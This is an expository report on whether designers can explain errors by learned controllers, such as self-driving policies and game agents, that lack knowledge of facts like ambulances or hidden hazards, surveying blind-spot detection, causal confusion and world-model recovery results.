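# Whether designers can understand learned controllers that lack knowledge of their environment

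## Learned controllers and the knowledge they lack

A learned controller is a program that chooses actions in an environment by a rule it acquired from data or from trial and error, rather than one a programmer wrote. The planner that steers a self-driving car can be a learned controller, and so can the program that moves a warehouse robot or plays a video game. The rule, which maps what the controller observes to an action, is called a *policy*. Engineers usually store it in a deep neural network as a large set of numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can read the policy from those numbers the way they can read a program. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Renault, Thales and other firms, distinguishes classical software, whose behavior is set by instructions, from learned components, whose behavior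 is set by data.

Errors in classical software can usually be traced to a wrong line of code. A learned controller can err even if every number in its network is just what training should have produced, since its training may have left out something it needed to know. Designers then have to explain a decision by what the controller never learned, and how far they can do so is an open question.

In this report, a controller has knowledge of a fact if its actions vary with that fact in the way that acting well requires. The word is not meant in a mental sense. The controller lacks that knowledge if the fact matters in use but the training scenario left it out. The training scenario is the simulator, recordings or demonstrations from which the controller learned, plus the reward if there was one.

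### How a controller gets its policy

A *state* is the full situation at one moment. An *observation* is the part of the state that reaches the controller. A *feature* is a single item in a description of the state, such as the speed of the car ahead. A *reward* is a number that scores the immediate result of an action. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) uses π for a policy, which assigns each state either an action, π(s) = a, or a probability for each possible action. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. A controller that receives only an observation o must choose its action from o alone, written π(o).

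In reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, the controller repeatedly acts, the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's numbers to make actions with better results more likely. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, train a driving policy this way for a car that they hope to run in the Estonian city of Tartu. Each episode puts 32 vehicles into a 200-metre square of the city's map for at most 40 seconds, and one shared policy drives them all, which engineers call self-play. Every tenth of a second the policy receives a list of numbers giving the positions, sizes and speeds of the nearest 63 objects, the nearest 200 pieces of road line, the colour of the traffic lights, its own speed, the next two waypoints and a few similar values. It returns a steering angle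 and an acceleration. The reward adds 0.25 for each waypoint and subtracts for collisions, red lights and harsh acceleration, with small extra terms for keeping to the lane and moving along. One of the networks went through 630 years' worth of driving. But the policy learned only from the list, the simulated city and the reward, so a fact that appears in none of them could not shape it.

The other route is imitation, in which designers record people doing the task and adjust the network until its actions match theirs. This requires no reward, and the recordings capture much that nobody would think to write down. But they contain few rare events, which *TerraTransfer++* (2026) gives as a reason to train driving policies without any demonstrations. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) points out that policies trained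 purely by self-play meet only copies of themselves, and can settle on driving conventions that work well but are alien to people. The paper adds 30 minutes of human driving to correct this.

Designers can also simulate rare events. Waymo (2026) describes a simulator that generates camera and lidar data for things its cars could hardly record at scale, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. The Decoder reports Waymo's claim that most simulators in the industry learn only from a company's own driving data and so cannot go far beyond what its cars have encountered. Waymo's kind of simulator widens the training scenario considerably, but someone still has to think of the rare events to include.

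### Three ways for a fact to go missing

Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a car that learned to drive, turn and stop in a simulator without ambulances or fire trucks. On a real street, the car confidently keeps going when an ambulance is close by and it should pull over. "The simulator had no ambulances" can describe three different faults, each of which needs a different repair.

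The ambulance may be absent from the inputs. The Tartu policy comes close to this: its designers left the class of each object out of the observation, because the perception software on their real car does not tell pedestrians from vehicles either. An ambulance and a delivery van of the same size, in the same place and at the same speed, would produce the same numbers. This is *state aliasing*: two situations that need different actions look identical to the controller. What follows is a small piece of logic. Let o be the observation that the van and the ambulance share. The policy has one answer, π(o), for both. "Drive on" is wrong for the ambulance and "pull over" is wrong for the van, while a policy that picks at random between them only spreads the error over both. More practice in the same simulator cannot help, however long it lasts, as Ramakrishnan and colleagues stress. (Their term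 for such an observation is a *blind spot*, if the learned action is unacceptable in at least one real situation behind it.)

In practice, aliasing is often partial. Ambulances tend to be large and brightly coloured, so a controller that receives size or colour has some information for telling them apart, even without a feature for "emergency vehicle". Memory can also help, because an ambulance may move through traffic over several seconds in a way that no van does. One of the two networks from Tartu has this kind of memory, while the other receives only the current input.

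A car with cameras does receive different inputs from the van and the ambulance, because the flashing lights are in the image. If no training scene contained an ambulance, however, training did not teach the network to respond to that difference. A network returns some output for any input, and the output can be close to arbitrary when the input is unlike everything in training. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a robot whose terrain recogniser was trained on grass and dirt and then encounters lava. The recogniser gives the lava a meaningless label, the robot computes a meaningless reward from that label, and it may well drive in. Sisask and colleagues suspect that a milder form of this problem made cars stop halfway through tight turns on maps they had not trained on. More training does help with this fault, provided that it includes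 the missing ambulances, lava or turns.

If ambulances are added to the simulator and the cameras can see them, but the reward still consists of points for progress and penalties for collisions, the car will learn not to hit an ambulance. It will have no reason to learn to make way for one, because making way takes time and earns nothing. The reward omits the fact that ambulances need a clear road, so the policy may be perfect by the designers' measure. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, give the example of a car that drives fast through puddles and drenches pedestrians, which is optimal if only travel time counts. They also distinguish observing an effect from recognising it as bad. For example, a robot's sensors can detect a scratch it left on a wall even if nothing in its model marks scratches as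 undesirable. Better sensors and more varied scenes therefore do not fix an omission in the reward. A controller trained by imitation has no reward, and it can learn to make way from the example of people who pull over, but only if the recordings include some ambulances.

From outside, the three faults can look the same. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) also uses lava as an example, and notes that a robot that steps into it may have no lava in its state description, too small a penalty for it, or both. The paper also checks whether any better action existed, which is easy to forget. A delivery robot may fail because its model lacks slippery tiles, or because a new pallet blocks every route. Likewise, a car in a narrow tunnel cannot pull over for an ambulance whatever it has learned, so looking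 for missing knowledge there would waste time.

### Known and unknown omissions

The designers of a simulator without ambulances presumably know that ambulances exist, and either left them out to save work or had not yet added them. Only the controller lacks the fact. Some known omissions are deliberate. The Tartu simulator multiplies every steering and acceleration command by a factor between 0.9 and 1.1 and hides the factor from the policy, so the policy has to cope with cars that respond slightly differently. Its reward contains no penalty for running a stop line, because the map does not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, which are far more common in Tartu. Anyone who sees the policy roll through an empty junction with a stop sign can find the likely reason in the designers' description.

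In other cases the designers lack the fact as well. Saisubramanian and colleagues recall a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that mistook the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor for dust and locked into it. The problem came to light only once the product was in use in Asia. Many people could have told the designers that customers might sleep on the floor, so an omission unknown to the designers is usually known to someone else. This matters for methods that rely on an *oracle*, a person or program that sees the full situation and can judge or correct the controller's action, because the oracle may supply what the designers missed. If nobody has yet noticed a fact, such as an odd effect of a new road surface on a sensor, even an oracle can only object to the outcome.

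Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that for complex tasks no one can write a complete list of the scenarios in which the system may fail. They distinguish this *incompleteness* from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position is uncertain, but engineers can quantify the uncertainty and reason with it. A gap in the formulation of the problem biases the result by an amount that nobody has quantified. They argue that the need for explanations comes from such gaps, because an explanation is one way to make their effects visible. This argument gives a reason to want explanations but doesn't show that they work. If designers know what the formulation omits, they can often test for it without an explanation, for example by staging a test with an ambulance. An explanation would be most valuable when the omission is unknown, but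 it would then have to point to something that no one had thought of.

An omission can also pass from unknown to known. Self-driving cars in Boston used to stop for seagulls that would not leave the road. Engineers then realized that a car can edge forward to startle the birds, and they added this missing knowledge. Afterward the missing fact looks obvious, and it is hard to tell whether a method of explanation revealed it or only matched what people already knew. Experiments have the same problem. Alice, the fictional designer in the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, has never thought of lava, but the researchers who drew her map have. If someone removes a fact on purpose and a method then recovers it, the result is direct evidence about known omissions, but applying it to unknown ones requires a further argument that the method did not benefit from what the researchers knew.

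### What it could mean to understand an error

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) objected that researchers used "interpretability" as if it were a technical term, although it had no agreed meaning. "Understanding an error" has the same problem unless one says what the designers should be able to do. From easiest to hardest, this could mean predicting where the controller will err, finding what caused the decision, naming the missing fact, or knowing how far the fault extends and what would repair it.

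Prediction requires the least insight. Someone who notices that the car misbehaves mostly on the street past the hospital can predict further errors there without ever thinking of ambulances. Doshi-Velez and Kim propose a test of this ability, in which a person receives an explanation and an input and must predict the system's output, whether or not that output is correct. For the driver, prediction may be all that matters. MIT News gives the example of a car that inexplicably brakes and blocks an oncoming emergency vehicle, where a person may have only moments to react. Ideally, the controller itself would give a warning. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 report from the US standards institute NIST, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues ask that a system identify cases for which it was not designed. A controller whose inputs do not distinguish ambulances from vans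 cannot identify an encounter with an ambulance as such a case.

Designers have two main families of tools for finding what drove the decision. *Attribution* scores how much each part of an input contributed to a decision. The related counterfactual explanation looks for the part of the input that would have to change for the action to change. With these tools, a designer might learn that the car kept its speed because the lane ahead was clear, and that the vehicle behind had almost no influence. The other family tries to match *concepts*, facts in human words such as "close to cyclist", to activity inside the network. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) take this second approach in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*. Their system explains what a car is doing with phrases such as "approaching pedestrians".

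Either kind of tool can produce an explanation that is plausible but wrong. Suppose that in the recordings used to train a car, the surrounding traffic always pulled over when an ambulance came, and the car learned to copy its neighbours. This is a *spurious correlation*, a link that holds in the training data but fails in use, in this case when an ambulance comes and there are no other cars to copy. A picture that highlights the ambulance would satisfy most viewers, even though the car was responding to its neighbours. A *faithful explanation* identifies what actually produced the decision. Phillips and colleagues distinguish faithfulness from whether people understand the explanation and from whether the decision was right. The second distinction helps in studying errors, because a bad decision can have a perfectly accurate explanation.

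Identifying a fact the controller lacks differs from identifying what drove its decision, which is by definition something present. Attribution divides credit among the inputs the controller received, so an ambulance that was never in those inputs gets no score. To find the missing fact, designers have to compare the controller with the world outside it. If they know about the omission, they may be able to do this without examining the network's internals, by reviewing a list of what they left out of the simulator, though they would still have to show that this omission and not another produced the error. If they don't know about the omission, it won't be on the list, and a person must think of it. A full answer would also say whether the fact was missing from the inputs, the training experience or the reward.

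Even when designers know which fact a controller lacks, they may not know how far the fault extends. A car that fails to make way for ambulances with sirens on may also fail to make way for fire trucks, unmarked police cars, or ambulances with their sirens off. The repair depends on the extent of the fault and on where the fact is missing. Designers may need to add a sensor or feature if it is missing from the inputs, new scenes if it is missing from the controller's experience, or a new term if it is missing from the reward. Any of these changes can disturb behaviour that was fine before. For example, a car that now pulls over for ambulances may also pull over for every large white van. Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that a redesigned reward may make the controller worse at its main task or bring new risks, so the controller needs thorough evaluation before it is used again.

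## What theory says can be explained

Ramakrishnan and colleagues put the ambulance example into symbols. They write S_real for the set of situations that occur in the world and S_sim for the set of situations as the controller sees them. Each real situation s_real maps to one s_sim, but many real situations can map to the same one. This is state aliasing, if those situations need different actions. The policy π_sim, learned in the simulator, assigns an action to each s_sim. An oracle, which sees s_real, judges the action by a function A(s_real, a), which equals 0 if action a is acceptable in s_real and 1 if it isn't. A state s_sim is a blind spot, written B(s_sim) = 1, if at least one s_real that maps to it satisfies

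A(s_real, π_sim(s_sim)) = 1.

Aliasing depends on what the controller's inputs leave out, while a blind spot also depends on what the policy does and how strict the oracle is. If the policy happens to choose an action that is acceptable in every situation that maps to s_sim, there is aliasing but no blind spot. A controller whose inputs leave nothing out but which still chooses an unacceptable action also has a blind spot by this formula, because the formula doesn't include the reason for the action. Finding a blind spot therefore doesn't show what caused the error.

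### The ambulance in numbers

Suppose that driving on earns +1 if no ambulance is near and −100 if one is, while pulling over earns 0 either way. Let p be the share of look-alike situations that contain an ambulance. Driving on is then worth (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−100) = 1 − 101p on average.

| Policy | Average reward at p = 2% | Average reward at p = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Always drive on | −1.02 | +0.495 |
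| Always pull over | 0 | 0 |
| Pull over only for ambulances (needs to see them) | +0.98 | +0.995 |

If an ambulance is present in 2% of cases, the best policy that cannot see ambulances pulls over every time. In the other 98% of cases, the stop looks senseless. An engineer might search the car's perception system for an obstacle it falsely detected, although the network is doing as well as its inputs allow. If an ambulance is present in only 0.5% of cases, the best such policy never pulls over, so it drives past every ambulance it meets. The best policy changes when the probability of an ambulance, p, is 1/101, just under 1%.

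A car learns these policies only if its training scenario included ambulances and their penalties, even though its inputs did not show them. In a simulator without ambulances, p is zero during training, so the car learns to drive on, no matter how common ambulances are in the city where it later drives. The same gap in the inputs can therefore make a car far too cautious or not cautious at all, depending on the rewards it received in training.

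In road trials, one visit to s_sim that ends badly proves that it is a blind spot, but a safe visit proves only that this particular real situation was harmless. Ramakrishnan and colleagues stress that even many safe labels do not make a state safe. If ambulances appear in 2% of the look-alike situations, the chance of 150 safe visits in a row is 0.98^150, or about 5%. If they appear in 0.5%, the chance is 47%, and it takes about 600 safe visits to bring it down to 5%. These figures assume that visits are independent, so safe visits by a test fleet that circles the same quiet streets are even weaker evidence. To get more out of the labels, Ramakrishnan and colleagues assume that blind spots are correlated with features the controller does have, such as a vehicle's size or colour, so that labels from some states help to predict blind spots in others. They test this approach on modified versions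 of the games Catcher and FlappyBird.

### Same input, same explanation

Let θ be the parameters of a trained network and x its input, or the whole series of inputs so far if the network has memory. Attribution scores depend only on θ and x, and so does the internal activity that concept methods use, so we can write either kind of explanation as E(θ, x). If a van and an ambulance produce the same x, E(θ, x) is the same for both, and no one can use it to determine which is behind the car. A better method of computing E would not change this. A randomized method would produce the same distribution of explanations in both cases.

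The explanation cannot reveal that ambulances are the missing fact, because nothing in it depends on whether they exist. Suppose a car is trained in a simulator without ambulances and then used in two cities, only one of which has them. The car has the same θ in both cities, and the same x when it is on a street with a large vehicle behind it. Its explanation is therefore the same, even though driving on is a serious error in the city with ambulances and always right in the other.

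This stronger conclusion holds only if θ contains no trace of ambulances. The car that trained on real penalties at a rate of 0.5% does have a trace. If its network learned to predict the range of outcomes as well as the average, designers could see that driving on here usually earns +1 but earns −100 about once in 200 times. They would then know that something important is hidden from the car, but not what it is. If a controller's network also trained on text about traffic, its explanation might include the fact that ambulances can look like vans to its sensors, but it would include this for a van too.

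The argument also leaves out many cases that it may seem to cover, such as flashing lights that appear in the camera image but that the network ignores. A designer can edit the lights out of the image, see that the action stays the same, and conclude that the network does not use them. Someone must first think of the lights or search systematically through parts of the image, but both are possible in principle.

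The same-input argument also does not limit a designer who knows things that are in neither θ nor x. The designers of the Tartu policy know that its inputs omit the type of vehicle. They can stage the same road and traffic twice, once with a van and once with an ambulance, and if the car acts alike both times, the test supports the diagnosis. If they did not know about the omission, they would need some outside reason to look at vehicle types, such as an accident, an oracle's objection or a record from a sensor that the controller does not have.

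### What actions alone leave open

When a car fails to pull over, it can be hard to tell from its behavior whether its inputs lacked information or its reward left something out. A single failure may also be a random error by a car that usually pulls over.

Repetition helps to separate slips from other errors, since a car that only slips occasionally will pull over for most ambulances. *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2021) turns this idea into a statistical model. The model describes each real situation as a list of features. A vector b has a 1 for every feature the controller cannot observe, and a number η gives the rate at which the controller departs at random from the best action. The method computes the probability of each combination of b and η from a record of situations, actions and errors. If the errors cluster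 where ambulances are present, a hidden "ambulance" feature explains them better than noise does. One of the paper's tests uses a simulated colour-blind agent.

The observer in this method must know the full list of features and the best policy for the true situation, so the method can only identify missing facts that are already on the list. The model also does not allow for the controller having a different goal. A car that detects ambulances but gets no reward for making way will drive the same whether or not one is present. An observer using the model would probably conclude that the ambulance is hidden from the car, and the designers would then add a sensor that the car does not need.

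*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) describes how the goal, the way the environment works, and the policy determine one another. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a model of the environment. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the goal using a policy and a model, and the paper recovers the model from a policy and its goals. Each method needs two of these quantities to find the third, but a person watching a car has only its policy. One could distinguish a car that cannot detect ambulances from one whose goal gives it no reason to respond to them by changing the goal. If a controller accepts instructions and lets an ambulance pass when told to, its inputs must distinguish ambulances from vans.

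### Copying a driver who knew more

Controllers trained by imitation can lack information their demonstrators had. Suppose a human driver pulls over on hearing a siren, but the recording contains only camera images, and the ambulance isn't visible in them. Across a set of identical images, the driver pulled over in 2% and drove on in the rest. A network that learns to match the frequency of each choice will pull over at random 2% of the time, whether or not there is a siren. A network that learns a steering angle by minimising the squared error will learn the average. If the driver steered 10 degrees toward the kerb in the 2% and straight ahead otherwise, the network will steer 0.2 degrees toward the kerb every time, which the driver never did.

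The best-known example of a related fault involves a learner with too much information. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives an image of the windshield and the dashboard, and the other receives the same image with the dashboard masked. A light on the dashboard comes on as soon as the driver brakes. Both networks match the recordings well, but the one with the dashboard in view drives badly on the road because it learned to brake only if the brake light is already on. In the recordings, the driver was almost always braking when the light was on, since braking usually lasts longer than a moment. When the network itself drives, the light never comes on, because only braking turns it on and the network doesn't brake until it is lit.

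The same symptom appears in less tidy cases. De Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the inputs in several standard control tasks. In the Atari game Pong, they displayed it as a small number in the corner of the screen, and the network with this number predicted unseen demonstrations better but played worse. They also reproduce results by Wang and colleagues, who trained networks to drive in the video game GTA V with and without a record of the car's past positions. The network with the record predicted human driving better but drove only a little over half as far and had about twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38, though both figures varied widely). A designer who checks an imitator only against held-out recordings would therefore pick the network that performs worse in these cases.

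The brake light example can also be read as a case of missing knowledge. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) both treat the hazard on the road as a hidden common cause, which makes the driver brake and, through the braking, turns on the light. In the original example, the hazard is visible through the windshield, so the network could have used it. If the driver instead brakes for a siren and the recording has no sound, the brake light may be the best clue available. Masking the dashboard would then remove the brake light without giving the network a better clue.

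This limits the remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose. They describe the input by n separate factors and treat every subset as a possible set of causes for the driver's actions, which gives 2^n candidates. A single network learns a policy for every subset by training with randomly chosen factors masked. To find the right subset, the method either asks the expert what to do in the states where the masked policies disagree most, or lets the policies drive and compares their rewards. The result is close to an explanation in human terms, such as "this policy brakes because of the light". But every candidate is a subset of the inputs, which do not include the siren. *GABRIL* (2025) seeks a remedy by adding gaze data to the training. Gaze is evidence of what the demonstrator used, although it would not help much with a sound.

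### Recovering a world model from a policy

Several theorems since 2024 seem much more encouraging. They show that a sufficiently capable controller must contain a model of its environment that others can extract. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" remains ambiguous, and that even a plain policy can count as containing one. In these theorems, containing a world model means that someone could compute the model from the policy's choices. Richens and colleagues say their proof does not show that the controller uses such a model to plan.

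*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) studies controllers that perform well when their environment changes. The changes, called local interventions, alter one variable without regard to the others, for example by fixing its value or shifting an object's position. Each change may occur with only some probability, and the controller receives a description of it. If the controller's policy is optimal under all such changes, then for almost all decision problems its choices determine the complete *causal model* of everything that affects the reward, including variables the controller never observes. This model records which variables influence which others and how strongly, so it predicts what follows if someone forces a variable to a new value. If the policy has a little *regret*, meaning that its expected reward falls slightly short of that of the best policy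 with the same observations, the recovered model is approximate. Its error grows in proportion to the regret while the regret is small, and it may miss weak causal links.

The ambulance example shows how choices can reveal a hidden probability. Suppose a car cannot see ambulances but always acts optimally given what it is told about how common they are. Its designers know the rewards and want to find p, the natural share of situations with an ambulance. They make sure an ambulance is present in a randomly chosen share r of situations, and they tell the car r. The total share is now r + (1 − r)p, and the car switches from driving on to pulling over when this total reaches 1/101. If it switches at r = 0.49%, then p is about 0.5%. The designers can therefore learn how common ambulances are by watching when the car switches, without opening the network. Richens and Everitt's proof uses switching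 points of this kind, found across many mixtures of interventions.

Richens and Everitt's theorem covers only tasks in which the decision does not affect the reward through the environment, such as classifying an image. It does not cover driving, because a car's actions change the traffic around it. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to such cases, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up whose title mentions an extension to "mediation", the term for a decision's influence on the reward through the environment.

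Richens and colleagues (2025) do treat sequences of actions, but they replace changes in the environment with changes in the goal. Let P be the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Their method gives the controller an either-or goal: make n attempts at a in s, after committing by the first action to one of two outcomes, either that at most k attempts lead to s′ or that more than k do. A competent controller commits to the likelier outcome. If P is 0.3 and n is 20, it should switch from "more than k" to "at most k" near k = 6, and 6/20 recovers the 0.3. For a controller whose chance of success is always at least (1 − δ) times the best possible, on goals with up to n steps, the estimate P̂ satisfies

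|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The guarantee is weak for rare events, which include many of the omissions that matter in driving. For P = 2%, a perfect controller (δ = 0) and goals of 101 steps, the permitted error is 0.0198. This is nearly as large as P itself, so the bound barely rules out a recovered model in which the event never happens. Reducing the permitted error to a tenth of P would require goals of about 9,800 steps. Richens and colleagues conclude more generally that a controller with some failures or a limited horizon need not learn low-probability transitions. They also prove that nothing about P can be recovered from controllers that pursue only immediate results.

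It also assumes that the controller observes the full state, that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, and that every state can be reached from every other. Driving violates the last condition if a wrecked car cannot return to its earlier states. In practice the method may tolerate some violations. In a random test environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the trained controllers failed completely on some goals, so the formal guarantee gave no useful bound on the recovered model's error. The average error still fell roughly as 1/√n.

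Two papers from 2026 relax the assumptions. One of them, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026), proves a version of the theorem for controllers that act partly at random and see only part of the state, provided that δ is below one half. This version holds even if all states look the same to the controller. Cifuentes explains that the goals still refer to the real states, so the controller must in effect have the right probabilities to choose its first action. It can then reach the goal by moving at random, without ever detecting that it has done so. If the goals refer only to observations, an optimal controller need not contain a model of the hidden part of the world. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false. These exceptions probably apply to a car that receives its goals and rewards through the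 same incomplete inputs.

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) examines what a controller's memory must retain, assuming only that the controller performs well on average. Suppose two histories end in the same observation but call for opposite bets about what will happen next. In one, a vehicle has been weaving through traffic, and there is a 90% chance that it will try to overtake; in the other, it has kept its lane, and the chance is 10%. If the memory merges the two histories, the controller places the same bet in both cases. Nayebi's bound gives an average regret of at least 0.44 on such pairs, out of a maximum of 1. But if these pairs make up only 1% of the evaluation, the guaranteed regret is 0.0044, which is too small to notice. Nayebi therefore limits the conclusion to distinctions that the evaluation tests.

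In the same paper, Nayebi constructs two environments with different probabilities but the same optimal bets, so no one can tell from the bets which environment the controller is suited to. Similarly, the blind car never pulls over at 0.5% and wouldn't at 0.1% either. Offering the same bet at many different odds does recover the probability, much as varying r did above.

### Why a blind spot defeats the theorems

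All these results assume that the controller is competent over a wide range of changes or goals, but a controller with a blind spot may be incompetent exactly where designers need an explanation. The car trained in the simulator without ambulances drives on whatever r is, so it has no switching point from which designers could calculate p. They would learn that its policy does not respond to ambulances, but only if they had thought to vary ambulances.

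The contrapositive of Richens and Everitt's theorem still has some use. If no adequate causal model can be recovered from a controller, the controller does badly under some change, though the theorem does not identify which one.

The definition of regret creates another obstacle when inputs are missing. Richens and Everitt, like Nayebi, compare a controller with the best policy that has the same information. By this measure, the blind car that never pulls over at 0.5% has no regret in its own city, even though it drives past every ambulance. A designer would compare it with a car that can see ambulances and find a loss of 0.5 per encounter.

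The theorems also need a fixed list of variables. Richens and Everitt give a change to the set of environment variables as an example of a shift that their interventions do not naturally represent. The arrival of ambulances counts as an intervention if ambulances are on the list but never occurred in training, whereas nobody can ask about their arrival if they were left off the list. The distinction between known and unknown omissions therefore applies to the theorems too.

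Richens and colleagues offer a variant that seems better suited to finding errors. It assumes that the controller does well according to some model of its own, rather than in the real environment. The same procedure then recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate. If the recovered model predicted that large vehicles approaching from behind never need to pass, designers could compare it with real traffic and find the mistake. However, the variant's assumption is strong, because the controller must act consistently across many goals, and a network trained on one reward cannot receive most of those goals as input. Experiments would have to show whether existing driving policies come close enough to meeting it.

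Even a perfect recovered model might not explain a particular accident. Nayebi shows that knowing the probability of each outcome for each action does not, in general, determine what would have happened on a particular occasion if the controller had acted differently. For example, a model may show that pulling over prevents 90% of a type of collision, but not whether it would have prevented a particular one. Determining that requires further assumptions about how chance events would have turned out under the other action, unless the environment involves no chance.

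### Adding a variable that nobody gave the controller

A controller could also revise its own list of variables. *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that grows barley, choosing grain and fertiliser based on past harvests. One year, many crops come out deformed. A neighbouring farmer explains that a fungus spreads in high temperatures and that fungicide would protect the crops. The program has no variable for fungus and no action for applying fungicide, so it has to add both, work out how they relate to temperature and yield, and revise its reward function.

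The program stores its knowledge in a *decision network*, a diagram of actions, variables and rewards with arrows showing the dependencies. Each time the program revises the network, the result must be consistent and must allow for everything that has happened, however rarely. Among networks that meet these requirements, the program favors simple ones and changes as little as possible. Innes and colleagues report that, in simulations on randomly generated problems, it found optimal policies even when it started without variables that were critical to success.

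With this design, an explanation takes almost no extra work. Someone who compares the diagram before and after the bad harvest finds a new item called "fungus" with arrows to and from it. A neural network that had adjusted to the same harvests would contain no such label. The program can also find evidence that its diagram is incomplete. If reward depends only on the outcomes of a harvest, and two harvests agree on every outcome in the diagram but earn different rewards, then the diagram is missing an outcome. The corresponding test for the car would look for identical inputs and actions with rewards of +1 and −100, although in traffic chance may also cause such a difference.

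However, the program learns the name of the missing variable from the farmer. Innes and colleagues think the program would be unlikely to discover fungus by planting more crops. Their expert knows the true problem completely and always gives sincere, relevant advice. They also assume that the program's first list of variables is incomplete but contains no wrong ones, and that the program can observe any variable once it has learned of it. A car told about ambulances would still need a sensor that can detect them. The program cannot go back and check which past harvests had the fungus, so those harvests remain partly unexplained. Each harvest is also a separate decision with an immediate reward, so the method does not yet cover driving, where one action changes the situations that follow.

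## Tests that locate errors from behaviour alone

Researchers who deliberately remove a fact from a controller's inputs know what a method should find. In 2018, Ramakrishnan and colleagues used this approach to test whether an outsider can map a controller's blind spots using only its actions and an oracle's reactions to them. They trained controllers on two simple video games, then moved them to modified versions in which the controllers' inputs omitted something important.

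### Two games with a hidden fact

In Catcher, fruit falls straight down from a random point at the top of the screen, and the controller moves a paddle along the bottom to meet it. The controller receives the horizontal positions of the paddle and the fruit, and the fruit's height. In training, the reward is higher the closer the paddle is to the fruit's column. In the changed version, the left half of the screen works as before, but some of the fruit on the right half is bad. With bad fruit, the reward is higher the further away the paddle is, and the controller loses 100 points if the paddle is directly underneath. The controller's inputs don't show whether fruit is good or bad, so the trained controller moves the paddle towards both.

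In FlappyBird, the controller has no information about what the pipes are made of. It makes a bird flap or fall to pass through the gaps between pipes, based on the bird's height and speed, the heights of the upper and lower pipes, and the distance to them. It earns 10 points for each pipe it passes, loses 10 for a crash, and earns a small bonus while the bird flies high, so it learns to stay high and swoop down for low gaps. In the changed version, steel pipes work as before, but some pipes are copper, and copper pipes near the ground can let a heavy wind through. The penalty for flying high in front of one of these is 100 points.

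The oracle in these experiments was a program. Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained another policy on the changed game with the hidden fact visible, which gave them an estimate of how much each action is worth in each situation. The strict version of the oracle accepts only the best action, while the lenient version rejects only costly mistakes. Both versions needed the fact that training left out, since otherwise the oracle would have chased bad fruit too. Every method below has some form of this requirement, but it is mildest here because the oracle only has to reject bad actions. For example, a driving instructor who brakes for an ambulance has to see it but doesn't have to name it, and the designers need never have thought of ambulances.

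### Turning objections into a map

The easiest way to collect feedback is to let the oracle play. At each step of the demonstration, the method compares the oracle's action with the one the controller would have chosen, and records a possible blind spot if they differ. This produces false alarms, because two different actions can both be acceptable, but the oracle can clear these up in a later review. Alternatively, the controller plays and the oracle corrects it whenever an action is unacceptable. Corrections produce no false alarms, but someone has to supervise constantly. For comparison, Ramakrishnan and colleagues drew situations at random from the whole game and had the oracle respond to them, although they note that no person would give feedback that way.

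Because good and bad fruit look the same to the controller, labels for one observation often conflict, and a majority vote would usually label such a state safe. The 2018 method uses an algorithm that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It averages each state's labels to get a rough estimate of whether the state is a blind spot. From these estimates, it calculates how often blind spots and safe states each get bad labels. It then uses the two rates to improve the estimates, and repeats the process until they settle.

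Suppose the method estimates that 20% of states are blind spots, that a blind spot gets a bad label 30% of the time, and that a safe state gets one 2% of the time. A state with three good labels and one bad one then has a 58% probability of being a blind spot, although a majority vote would call it safe. If the labels come from corrections, safe states never get bad labels, so a single bad label is enough to identify a blind spot.

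Most states never get a label, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues train a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to predict from the controller's own inputs whether a state is a blind spot. Blind spots are rare, and a classifier that labelled every state safe would usually be right, so the researchers repeat the known blind spots in the training data until the two classes balance. They then use held-out data to set the alarm threshold so that the share of flagged states matches the share of blind spots in the feedback.

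In Catcher, the controller's inputs help predict blind spots because bad fruit falls only on the right. If bad fruit fell everywhere, a fruit's position would predict blind spots much less accurately.

### The effect of who chooses the situations

Ramakrishnan and colleagues score the classifier by F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of flagged states that really are blind spots, and recall is the share of the real blind spots that the classifier flags. F1 equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is 1 for a perfect classifier and falls toward 0 if either quantity does. These are the scores for Catcher:

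| Feedback | Strict oracle, labelled states | Strict oracle, new states | Lenient oracle, labelled states | Lenient oracle, new states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random situations, action judged | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.825 | 0.700 |
| Random situations, mismatches only | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.837 | 0.833 |
| Demonstrations, mismatches reviewed | 0.476 | 0.453 | 0.084 | 0.152 |
| Demonstrations, mismatches only | 0.487 | 0.477 | 0.209 | 0.274 |
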